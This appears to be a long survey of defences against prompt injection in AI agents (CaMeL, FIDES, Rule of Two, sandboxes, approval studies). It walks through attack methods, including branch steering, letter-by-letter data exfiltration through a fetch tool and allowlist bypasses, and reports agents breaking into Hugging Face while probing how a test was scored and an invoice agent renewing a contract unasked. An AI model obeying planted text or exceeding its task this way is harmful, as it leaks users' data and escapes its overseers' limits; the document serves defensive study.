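This design can handle some of the tasks that a fixed plan can't. Suppose a user wants her assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. FIDES gives the emails to a quarantined model, which may answer only yes or no. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the details into a hidden value, which goes to the calendar tool. An attacker can still add a false meeting to the calendar, but he can't make the planner forward her mail, because a yes or no can't carry a new instruction.

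Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks and, in the other columns, the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
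| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies stopped all the attacks on both agents. AgentDojo's automatic checks counted a few attacks as successful, but the researchers rejected these after reading the records. Hiding the data helped the agent complete more tasks under the policies. With policies on, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. Without any protection, the ordinary agent completed 84%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that made better use of the hidden values, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 percentage points. These results can't be compared directly with CaMeL's because the models were different.

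The zeros in the table also depend on favourable labelling. AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that its attacks use. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would choose. The version they tested also lacked the restriction to yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

Like CaMeL, FIDES doesn't stop every side channel. Its formal guarantee covers direct flows of data, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls might still infer something about the data it read.

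### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably secure with current language models, so they suggest building agents for narrower jobs. Their guiding principle is that after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

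| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little through the results, but the agent can't use them either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change the content of an email the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice | Get his own file counted as an invoice |
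| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Supply a false value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of an email, unless a policy prevents it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the search that the request starts |

The last pattern deals with dishonest users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include text meant to make it offer a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the request. The model writes its reply from the search results alone, so the text about the discount is no longer in its input.

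Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten imagined applications, from a booking assistant to a software-engineering agent. They reason about the designs but don't test them experimentally. CaMeL tries to protect an assistant that can do many things. A company with a simple customer-service bot could use the first pattern instead and avoid writing detailed policies.

### Agents that operate a screen

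A plan made in advance works best when the agent's tools behave predictably. An agent that uses a computer through its screen normally looks at the screen before every click, and the screen may contain an attacker's text.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write the entire plan before the agent processed anything on the screen, so the plan had to allow for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. Plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for an AgentDojo task. About half of each plan was fallbacks that the agent never used.

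They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. They report that the system completed up to 57% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, it completed 28%. The CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a FIDES version used almost 30 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planner at every step.

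An attacker could no longer add actions to the plan, but he could influence which of its branches the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one demonstration, they made an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The plan included dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Extra checks, such as having a second model examine the screen, didn't reliably stop these attacks. CaMeL's policies are also hard to apply here, because a click could log the user in or delete her files, depending on where it lands.

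*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a system that goes back to planning one step at a time. It covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders before the planner sees the screen. If a shopkeeper wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description field, the planner commits to typing the hidden review there before any model reads it. The software then finds the field on the covered screen, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click either.

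Across 400 web tasks and three recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of tasks, compared with 55.1% for the undefended agent and 13.2% for an agent that used Foerster and colleagues' approach. Planning at each step therefore avoided most of the loss in usefulness. But Choudhary and colleagues ran no attacks, and instead support the system's security with a mathematical argument. The argument assumes that the software correctly identifies which parts of the screen are untrusted. If it treated a customer's review as part of the shop's own page, the planner would read the review.

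### When one agent gives orders to another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the group. They told a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, then put the summary into a written request to a third agent that sent messages.

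The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted. But the third treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the text directly. An instruction planted in the database made that agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies for this test, but the policies might not have helped, since the request arrived without the labels.

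The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate copies stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks but couldn't guarantee that protection. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

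### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke 12 defences that had looked strong on fixed tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that researchers had also tested defences outside the model mostly on fixed attacks. They then tried an adaptive attack on one such defence, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls and arguments.

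Progent's check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during a task. The researchers' adaptive attack targeted that model by trying to make the harmful action look like a legitimate part of the job. Averaged over three of AgentDojo's settings, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. Progent's developers had reported similar rates for their own adaptive attacks, about 0.5% to 4.2%.

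This is weak evidence that such defences withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack template by hand, while Nasr and colleagues used large automated searches. The softer wording meant to get the attack past the list-writing model may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model against which every attack in the office setting failed even with no defence. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind, and their results haven't been peer-reviewed.

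The defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

Nobody appears to have tested CaMeL or FIDES with a comparable search. Persuasive text would not get an attacker past their interpreters, so he would need to find a weakness in the labels or policies, or reach his goal using only permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only permitted actions. Changing the name of the document in Bob's meeting notes would be one such attack, because every step the assistant then took would be in the plan and allowed by the policy.

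## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do: the Rule of Two and related measures

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, found no production-ready version of CaMeL and no mainstream agent software that had adopted such a design. McKerchar advises companies to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

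### Three abilities that together allow theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three abilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

- It can reach private data.
- It reads untrusted content, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. The ability to communicate is easy to overlook, because loading an image or showing the user a link is enough to send data out. Users can combine all three by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. One GitHub connector had all three by itself, since it could read issues written by strangers, read the owner's private code, and open pull requests that exposed that code. Vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the way data gets out, but they can't do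 that for a set of tools a user has combined.

The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent that opens a window or deletes a calendar entry for an attacker may have leaked nothing.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to such actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

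- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

*Changing state* means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a calendar or a window shutter. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker could email it an instruction to forward the inbox to him. To guard against this, the developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or require the user to approve any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

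Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers an agent's ability to change state. He objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as those inside a sealed test environment. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

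On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule is stricter than it looks. A tool that can do serious damage gives an agent two of the three properties, access to a sensitive system and the power to change it, so adding untrusted input gives the agent all three. For actions such as paying a bill or opening a window, the rule therefore reduces to one condition, that an agent that has read a stranger's text may not take them unsupervised. This is close to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle. With data theft, the three properties are more clearly separate, and the developer can choose which to remove.

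### The rule applied to the five attacks

Judging by the published accounts, all five agents had all three properties.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Change or communication | A property to remove | Cost to its job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (EchoLeak) | Outsiders' emails | The employee's mail and files | Answers that loaded images through an outside request | Communication: no external images or links in answers | Some answers lose pictures and links |
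| Cline's triage agent | Issue titles | A cache shared with the publishing workflow | Shell commands, replies to issues | Sensitive access: no shell, so no route to the cache | It can't run code to investigate a bug |
| Ambient-code's reviewer | Pull requests and their instruction files | The project's review process | Comments, including approvals | Untrusted input: review only trusted authors | Strangers' changes get no automatic review |
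| OpenClaw | Web pages | The owner's files, keys and accounts | Shell commands, web requests | Sensitive access: a separate machine without her accounts | It can't manage her mail or calendar |
| Gemini | Calendar invitations | Home devices, email | Operating devices, opening links | Unsupervised change: confirm each device action | An extra question each time |

Copilot would have lost little, while OpenClaw would have lost most of what people install it for.

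To apply the rule correctly, a developer has to know everything that the agent's machine can reach. Cline's maintainers could have applied it and still misjudged their agent's access. The agent's token couldn't change the code, and the code was public, so the agent seemed to have little sensitive access. But it got sensitive access through a cache that no one had listed among its tools.

At ambient-code, the model refused the attacker's instructions, and an allowlist had already limited the changes the model could make. Most of hackerbot-claw's successful attacks were on ordinary workflows that had no agent, so the Rule of Two did not apply to them.

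### Agents that satisfy the rule separately

Suppose a company has one agent that researches suppliers on the web and saves notes to a shared folder, but has no access to private data. A second agent reads the company's files, including that folder, and sends email, but never opens web pages or messages from strangers. Each agent seems to have only two properties. An attacker's web page could still get an instruction into the notes, and the second agent would read it as an internal document. Separate copies of CaMeL failed in much the same way when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested them.

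Data can also pass between agents before it leaves the cluster. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) considers research computing clusters, where many users' agents share storage. One hijacked agent can copy sensitive data to a shared location, and another can pick it up and send it out. Neither looks suspicious by itself. The paper's system, AEGIS, monitors every agent on the cluster and raises an alert if one reads from a location where another has recently written. It also checks each agent's actions against a list of permitted files, sites and tools.

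In one of the team's tests, the lists alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. The team built the attacks itself, and they covered only four types. AEGIS collects its evidence at intervals, one second in the main tests, and acts after a violation. It might interrupt the theft of a large dataset, but a password could be stolen before it responds.

A single agent can pass text to itself in the same way, through its memory. Meta applies its rule within a session and treats a fresh context as a new start, but the false claim in Walsh's emails entered OpenClaw's memory in one session and took effect in later ones. If an agent can write to its memory after reading untrusted text, the memory counts as untrusted input the next time the agent loads it. McKerchar recommends logging every such write as a security event.

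Meta allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because the web text is still in the context.

The rule also depends on what counts as trusted. Someone else may control a friend's email account, or the friend may forward a stranger's message. An agent with only two of the three properties can still give its user a false answer, a risk Meta leaves outside the rule's scope.

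### Sandboxes and outbound limits

If only an instruction removes a property from an agent, the model can restore it by ignoring the instruction, so software outside the model has to enforce the limit. A *sandbox* does this by restricting which files a program can read or write and which systems it can contact. Claude Code offers one that the operating system enforces, and OpenClaw can run its tools in a separate container for each session. McKerchar notes that both are off by default.

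A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing what it needs for its work. If the agent holds a key and can reach the internet, an attacker can make it send the key out from inside the sandbox. Companies can reduce that risk by letting the agent connect only to approved sites.

Such lists have often had holes. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes several:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. Researchers at Prompt Armor supplied it with their own API key and had it upload the user's files to their account.
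- Google's coding tool Antigravity permitted a public site where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.
- Salesforce's policy for its agent included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered it and received customer data there.

EchoLeak had used a permitted Teams address in a similar way. Restricting an agent to a list of permitted sites doesn't restrict who receives the data there.

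Checking whole addresses is stricter, but data can still leak. Claude's web-fetching tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, so the model couldn't write a secret into a new one. But the tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the agent it had to spell out its user's name to find her profile. Each link Claude opened revealed another letter to his server. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

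### Credentials the agent can't keep or see

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to give an agent a short-lived credential for one task and one service, rather than a password or a lasting API key. The token stolen from awesome-go expired after about an hour, while the one stolen from Cline still worked eight days after the flaw became public. An hour is still plenty of time to publish a malicious release, so the credential's permissions also have to be too narrow to allow that.

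A company can go further and keep the credential away from the agent. The agent requests a tool by name, and a separate program adds the credential and returns only the result. McKerchar warns that if the agent still writes the web request, an attacker can redirect it, with the credential attached, to his own server. It is safer for the program to build the whole request from a fixed template and let the agent fill in only certain values. However, someone then has to write a template for each service, and the agent can't explore an unfamiliar service.

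Hiding passwords from a hijacked agent doesn't stop it from misusing a permitted tool. If it can call a tool that changes the rules of the company's firewall, it doesn't need to see the firewall's password.

### Lists of permitted actions

The allowlist at ambient-code was narrow, but users tend to make such lists too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without approval. Many had allowed any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program.

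Progent, the defence that Narisetty and colleagues attacked, uses a policy specific to each task. If a user asks her agent to pay this month's electricity bill, the policy could permit the agent to read the bill and make one payment of up to $200 to the electricity company. If text planted in the bill causes the model to request a payment to someone else, ordinary software checks the request against the policy and refuses it.

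Few people would write a new policy for every request, so Progent has a language model do it. Narisetty and colleagues targeted that model in their adaptive attack. Locking the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted would protect the model, but the agent would get stuck whenever the policy omitted a necessary step. McKerchar suggests that companies first run such rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked.

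A policy can also get every detail right and still permit the wrong action. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but renewing the contract is a new legal commitment that nobody had asked the agent to make.

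### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to individual ChatGPT users in June 2026. It is an optional setting that mainly restricts external communication. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives these changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Uses stored copies of pages only |
| Images | May not appear in ordinary answers; ChatGPT may not retrieve them from the web |
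| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Can't use the network |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis, but the user can still upload them |
| Apps connected to a personal account | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |

When an agent reads a stored copy of a page, it sends no request to the attacker's server, so the page's address can't carry a secret to that server. The ShadowLeak attack ran through Deep Research, so it could not have worked with that feature off.

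With Lockdown Mode on, an uploaded file or a stored page can still contain planted instructions that may distort ChatGPT's answer. Company accounts can also keep their connected apps, so administrators have to decide which are safe. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they know that an attacker couldn't see the result. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex.

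Willison approves of the setting because it doesn't rely on a model to detect attacks. He adds that its existence implies that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably prevent this kind of theft.

### Asking a person first

Human approval is the usual way to supervise an agent that needs all three properties. The user knows what she asked for, so she may stop a payment that satisfies every rule but goes to the wrong company. But her approval covers only the action she is asked about. If she blocks an email, the agent has still read the private files and might send them out through another permitted tool.

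The user also has to read the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people miss a dangerous one. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

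The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for *auto mode*, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions.

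The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have blocked 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios tried ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the attacks almost never succeeded without it. With permission checks off, the average success rate was 0.09%, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts if Anthropic averaged over the same three models. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, not against auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

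Even a user who reads carefully can be fooled if the request doesn't show what will happen. In a test of Gemini, SafeBreach attached a user's "yes" to a request she had never heard. In Willison's example, which could mislead both people and classifiers, a package's documentation tells the agent to run a helper program that fetches some files before testing. The command is what it appears to be, but the helper is malicious and sends out any data it can find. Cline's agent installed a package for a similar reason.

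McKerchar proposes asking people to approve only rare or irreversible actions, and having them confirm with a passkey, a cryptographic login that a fingerprint can unlock. Each confirmation would apply to one specific request, so the agent couldn't fake or reuse it, but a person could still approve a request they misunderstood.

### Advice from governments and the industry

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on agents. The US took part through both CISA and the National Security Agency. According to CISA (2026), the main advice is to avoid giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The guidance also recommends layered defences, strong identity controls, continuous monitoring, and managing the risks of agents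 within a company's existing security framework.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also recommends considering whether a company needs an agent at all. For repetitive tasks, it suggests looking at alternatives that may carry less risk, including doing less of the task or dropping it if it has little value. Dropping the task is sensible for something like a weekly report that nobody reads. A fixed program can also do many routine jobs without interpreting a stranger's text as an instruction.

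The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divided up the responsibility a month later in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It makes model developers responsible for anticipating how people will use their models and for continuing to work on defences against injection. *Deployers*, which offer agents to users, can sandbox the agents, narrow their access, and monitor and log what they do. Merchants and other sites that agents visit may be able to check what an agent has authority to do. Users choose the tasks and grant the permissions.

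The Forum recommends that each group get guidance on the layers it controls, and favours limits outside the model that planted text can't override. Its weakest assumption is that users can manage permissions safely once they understand the risks. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, yet many have given their agents nearly unlimited shell access. The Forum also acknowledges that some forms of human approval may create only an illusion of oversight.

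### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

People want agents that can read their data, understand what is happening outside and act on it, roughly the combination that the Rule of Two prohibits. McKerchar calls the resulting risk "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that trial projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too much. Meta admits that its rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Approval also takes time. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although its adopters may already have been more productive.

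Willison replies that external communication is usually the easiest ability to restrict without making an agent much less useful. A user who wants a summary of her private files rarely needs the agent to contact an unfamiliar website in the same session. If she wants web research, a separate session can do it without access to the files. This works well for tasks that can be split up this way, but much less well for a personal assistant that has to answer strangers' emails using the owner's private information.

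Narrower tools can help with some of these harder cases. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day. The job needs all three properties, and asking for permission each time would defeat its purpose. But the developer could give the agent a tool that only adds events to the user's calendar, with no guests and no links. A malicious email could then create a false appointment, but it couldn't make the agent forward the user's mail. The software would still have to mark the event as coming from a stranger, or the next assistant to read the calendar might think the user wrote its title.

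## How the threat model differs from conventional intrusion

To begin a conventional intrusion, an attacker needs a flaw in software, a stolen credential or a person to deceive. In the five attacks, the attacker needed only an email address, a free GitHub account or a web page to get text to the agent. The table compares these attacks with a conventional intrusion. For hackerbot-claw, it covers only the attempt on ambient-code's reviewer, since most of that campaign was conventional. For Cline, it follows the route Khan described, which is probably how the intruder got in.

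| Attack | What the attacker needs first | How he gets in | Whose authority he uses | How reliably it works | What the logs show | What a fix looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional intrusion | A software flaw, a credential or someone to deceive | He runs code or logs in | That of the account or program he takes over | A good exploit works on most unpatched machines; phishing varies | Unfamiliar programs, logins or connections | A patch or a new password |
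| EchoLeak | The employee's email address | Copilot retrieves his email | The employee's | No published rate | An email, a question to Copilot, an image request to a Microsoft address | Microsoft changes Copilot on its own servers |
| Cline | A GitHub account | The triage agent reads his issue title | The build system's, then the publisher's | Claude complied in all of Khan's tests, but he gives no number | A public issue, failing nightly jobs, a release without the usual signed record | Remove the agent, the shared cache and the long-lived tokens |
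| Hackerbot-claw at ambient-code | A GitHub account | The reviewer loads his instruction file | The reviewer's, which covered comments | Two failures in two attempts | Public pull requests and Claude's written reasoning | Don't load instruction files from outsiders |
| OpenClaw | A web page and a server | The owner asks for a summary of the page | The owner's | No published rate | An altered task list, a visit to one server every 30 minutes | Require approval for commands, protect the task list |
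| Gemini | The user's email address | Gemini reads the title of his invitation | The user's | No published rate | An invitation and an ordinary device command | Ask the user before each action |

### Timing, and the flaws attackers still needed

At Cline and ambient-code, the agent started work when an outsider opened an issue or a pull request, so the attacker chose when the attack began. With EchoLeak and the calendar invitation, the attacker had to wait for the user to ask a suitable question. HiddenLayer's researchers also had to wait for OpenClaw's owner, but only once, because the altered task list then made the agent check their server every half hour.

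The attacks also depended to different degrees on ordinary flaws. In EchoLeak, the data could not have left without a gap in the link filter and a Teams address that fetched outside pages. At Cline, the attacker could not have moved beyond the triage machine if the publishing workflow had not shared its cache. Ambient-code's workflow was misconfigured and fetched an outsider's files before starting the reviewer.

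There was less to repair in OpenClaw and Gemini. OpenClaw failed to remove altered copies of its warning labels, but it ran shell commands without asking because its developers designed it to. Gemini's components all worked as Google intended. The main remedy is therefore to let these agents do less on their own.

An attacker can sometimes steer an agent through an ordinary software flaw, without planting any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read the user's Gmail and calendar. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but Claude for Chrome never checked that the click came from the user, so another extension could forge it with six lines of code. The attacker would first have to get their own extension into the user's browser, as in many conventional attacks, and checking for real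 clicks should stop the forgery completely.

### The NCSC's argument

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote his post in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who thought of prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. He thinks this is dangerous, because it leads them to expect a similar cure. His argument has four steps:

1. Engineers can cure SQL injection because a database can keep instructions separate from data. The same is true of other attacks in which data runs as code. Some ARM processors, for example, tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the difference.
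2. Current language models have no such separation. They predict the next token from all the text so far.
3. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.
4. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can confuse the model, and limit the harm that follows. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

The first premise is sound, though a database keeps the two apart only if programmers use parameterised queries. CaMeL gives an agent something comparable by keeping untrusted text away from its planner. Both models in CaMeL still fit the second premise, and planted text can still fool the one that reads it. But that doesn't mean the whole system must lack the separation too. David C seems to accept this, since he recommends CaMeL and the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. His third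 step is strongest for a single model that reads everything and chooses the actions. It also holds for jobs that CaMeL can't plan in advance, such as carrying out whatever is on a to-do list.

A model with no inherent separation between instructions and data might still learn one well enough for practical purposes, and models trained against injection now resist far more attacks than they did in 2024. But attackers look for the weakest point, so a low failure rate is less reassuring here than it is for random memory errors, which most companies ignore because they are so rare. Testing a trained model measures its resistance only to attacks that somebody has tried, whereas a parameterised query also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

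The third step is therefore a reasonable forecast, which is how David C words it, but not a proof. His second premise covers only current models, and a future model might handle data through a separate channel that can't carry instructions.

The advice in the fourth step holds up even if models improve a lot. If 1,000 planted instructions reach a company's agents in a year and each has a 0.1% chance of working, the company should expect one successful attack a year. Better training might reduce that to one in ten years, at least until attackers adapt. If the agents can't send anything outside the company, a successful attack does much less damage, however the attacker words the instruction.

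David C suggests judging the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads something from another party has only that party's privileges from then on. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant could do only what the stranger could do, which is little more than email the owner. Applied literally, the rule would stop the assistant from checking the owner's calendar to answer a stranger who asked for a meeting.

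### Agents and deceived employees

Companies already rely on people who can't always separate instructions from data. An employee who gets an email with new bank details from someone posing as a supplier may pay the wrong account, using her own login and legitimate authority. Training hasn't made staff immune to this, so companies accept some risk and limit it by requiring a second signature on large payments and a phone call to confirm new details.

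This comparison supports David C's advice to limit the harm, and it weakens any argument that an agent is unusable because an attacker can fool it. But agents differ from employees in ways that help the attacker. He can't practise on a copy of an employee, as he might with an agent, and a message that fools her may not fool her colleague. If many companies run the same model with similar software, a text that works on one agent has a good chance of working on others. An employee who nearly falls for a fraud may warn the whole office, while an agent starts its next session without remembering the attempt unless its software saved a note.

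Other differences help the defender. A company can have one agent read an email and another, which never sees it, make the payment, whereas it can't make an employee forget a misleading email before she approves a payment. The company can also check every action an agent requests against a fixed rule and keep a record of everything the agent read.

### Detection when the credentials are valid

A hijacked agent uses its normal account and machine, and often its usual tools, so a defender who looks only at logins and connections may see nothing wrong. Deceived or dishonest employees pose the same problem, so companies have some experience of looking for misuse by authorized users. Misuse is harder to spot in an agent because its normal behaviour is so varied. A payroll clerk rarely reads source code, but a general assistant might do it whenever someone asks.

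David C advises developers to record the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also recommends investigating failed calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine their text and may cause failures in the process. Checking failed calls will miss an attacker who practised on their own copy of the agent.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) suggests learning how fast employees normally use services such as Slack and GitHub, since an agent that controls a browser works at a different pace. This could reveal an outsider's agent using a stolen employee login, but it would not reveal that an attacker had taken control of a company's own agent, which works at the same speed either way.

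Even a complete record may not show why an agent acted. The log might hold the owner's request, eleven emails and a tool call that forwards a file, but nothing that connects the call to one of the emails. An investigator could rerun the model on the same context with one email removed and see whether it still forwards the file. The investigator would have to repeat each test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

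### Who gave the order

In a conventional intrusion, investigators try to connect the attacker to the account he used, the servers he controlled and the malware he left. With a hijacked agent, the first person investigators find in the log is usually the agent's owner. If a company's records show that an employee's AI assistant sent a client list to an outsider, the employee may look like the thief until somebody finds the text an attacker planted to hijack the assistant.

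The text that steered the agent may no longer exist. The account that opened the suspicious issue at Cline changed the issue's title five minutes later, and investigators know the original wording because a public archive had kept it. The owner of a web page can also change it after the agent's visit, so the log has to include the text the agent read, not just the address.

Finding the text doesn't necessarily identify its author. The sender may have used a throwaway account, or the attacker may have planted it in a comment on an honest person's site. A few sentences of English also contain less evidence about their author than custom malware does.

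Attackers who run their own agents can hide behind someone else's account too. Help Net Security describes a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, offered on a restricted criminal forum for use with stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API keys. The AI company's records would then point to the customer whose key was stolen, and the company would bill that customer for the attacker's use.

### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

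An agent can do harm under valid credentials even when no outsider has given it orders. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

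Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's planner, as CaMeL does, would stop an email from adding a step to the plan, but the planner could still write a harmful plan itself without any malicious text. Sandboxes, narrow credentials and limits on outside connections can help in both cases.

Running the same test with and without the outside text can help an investigator tell the cases apart. If the agent still misbehaves without the emails and web pages, an outsider's text is probably not the cause. Some cases fall in between. The invoice agent in OpenAI's guide, for example, tried to renew a subscription nobody had asked it to renew, but no one had set out to manipulate it. At Hugging Face, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so some may have joined because of what other agents wrote.

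### What people plant on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its software looked for common phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used Gemini to check whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the instructions were harmless or merely self-interested. Some site owners wanted chatbots to talk in a silly way or recommend their business. One tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

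Google found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, and thought most of them looked like experiments or pranks. It did not see significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many pages that represents.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the same archive. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Other searches brought their total to 15,387 instructions, which they sorted by purpose. An instruction could have more than one.

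| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---:|
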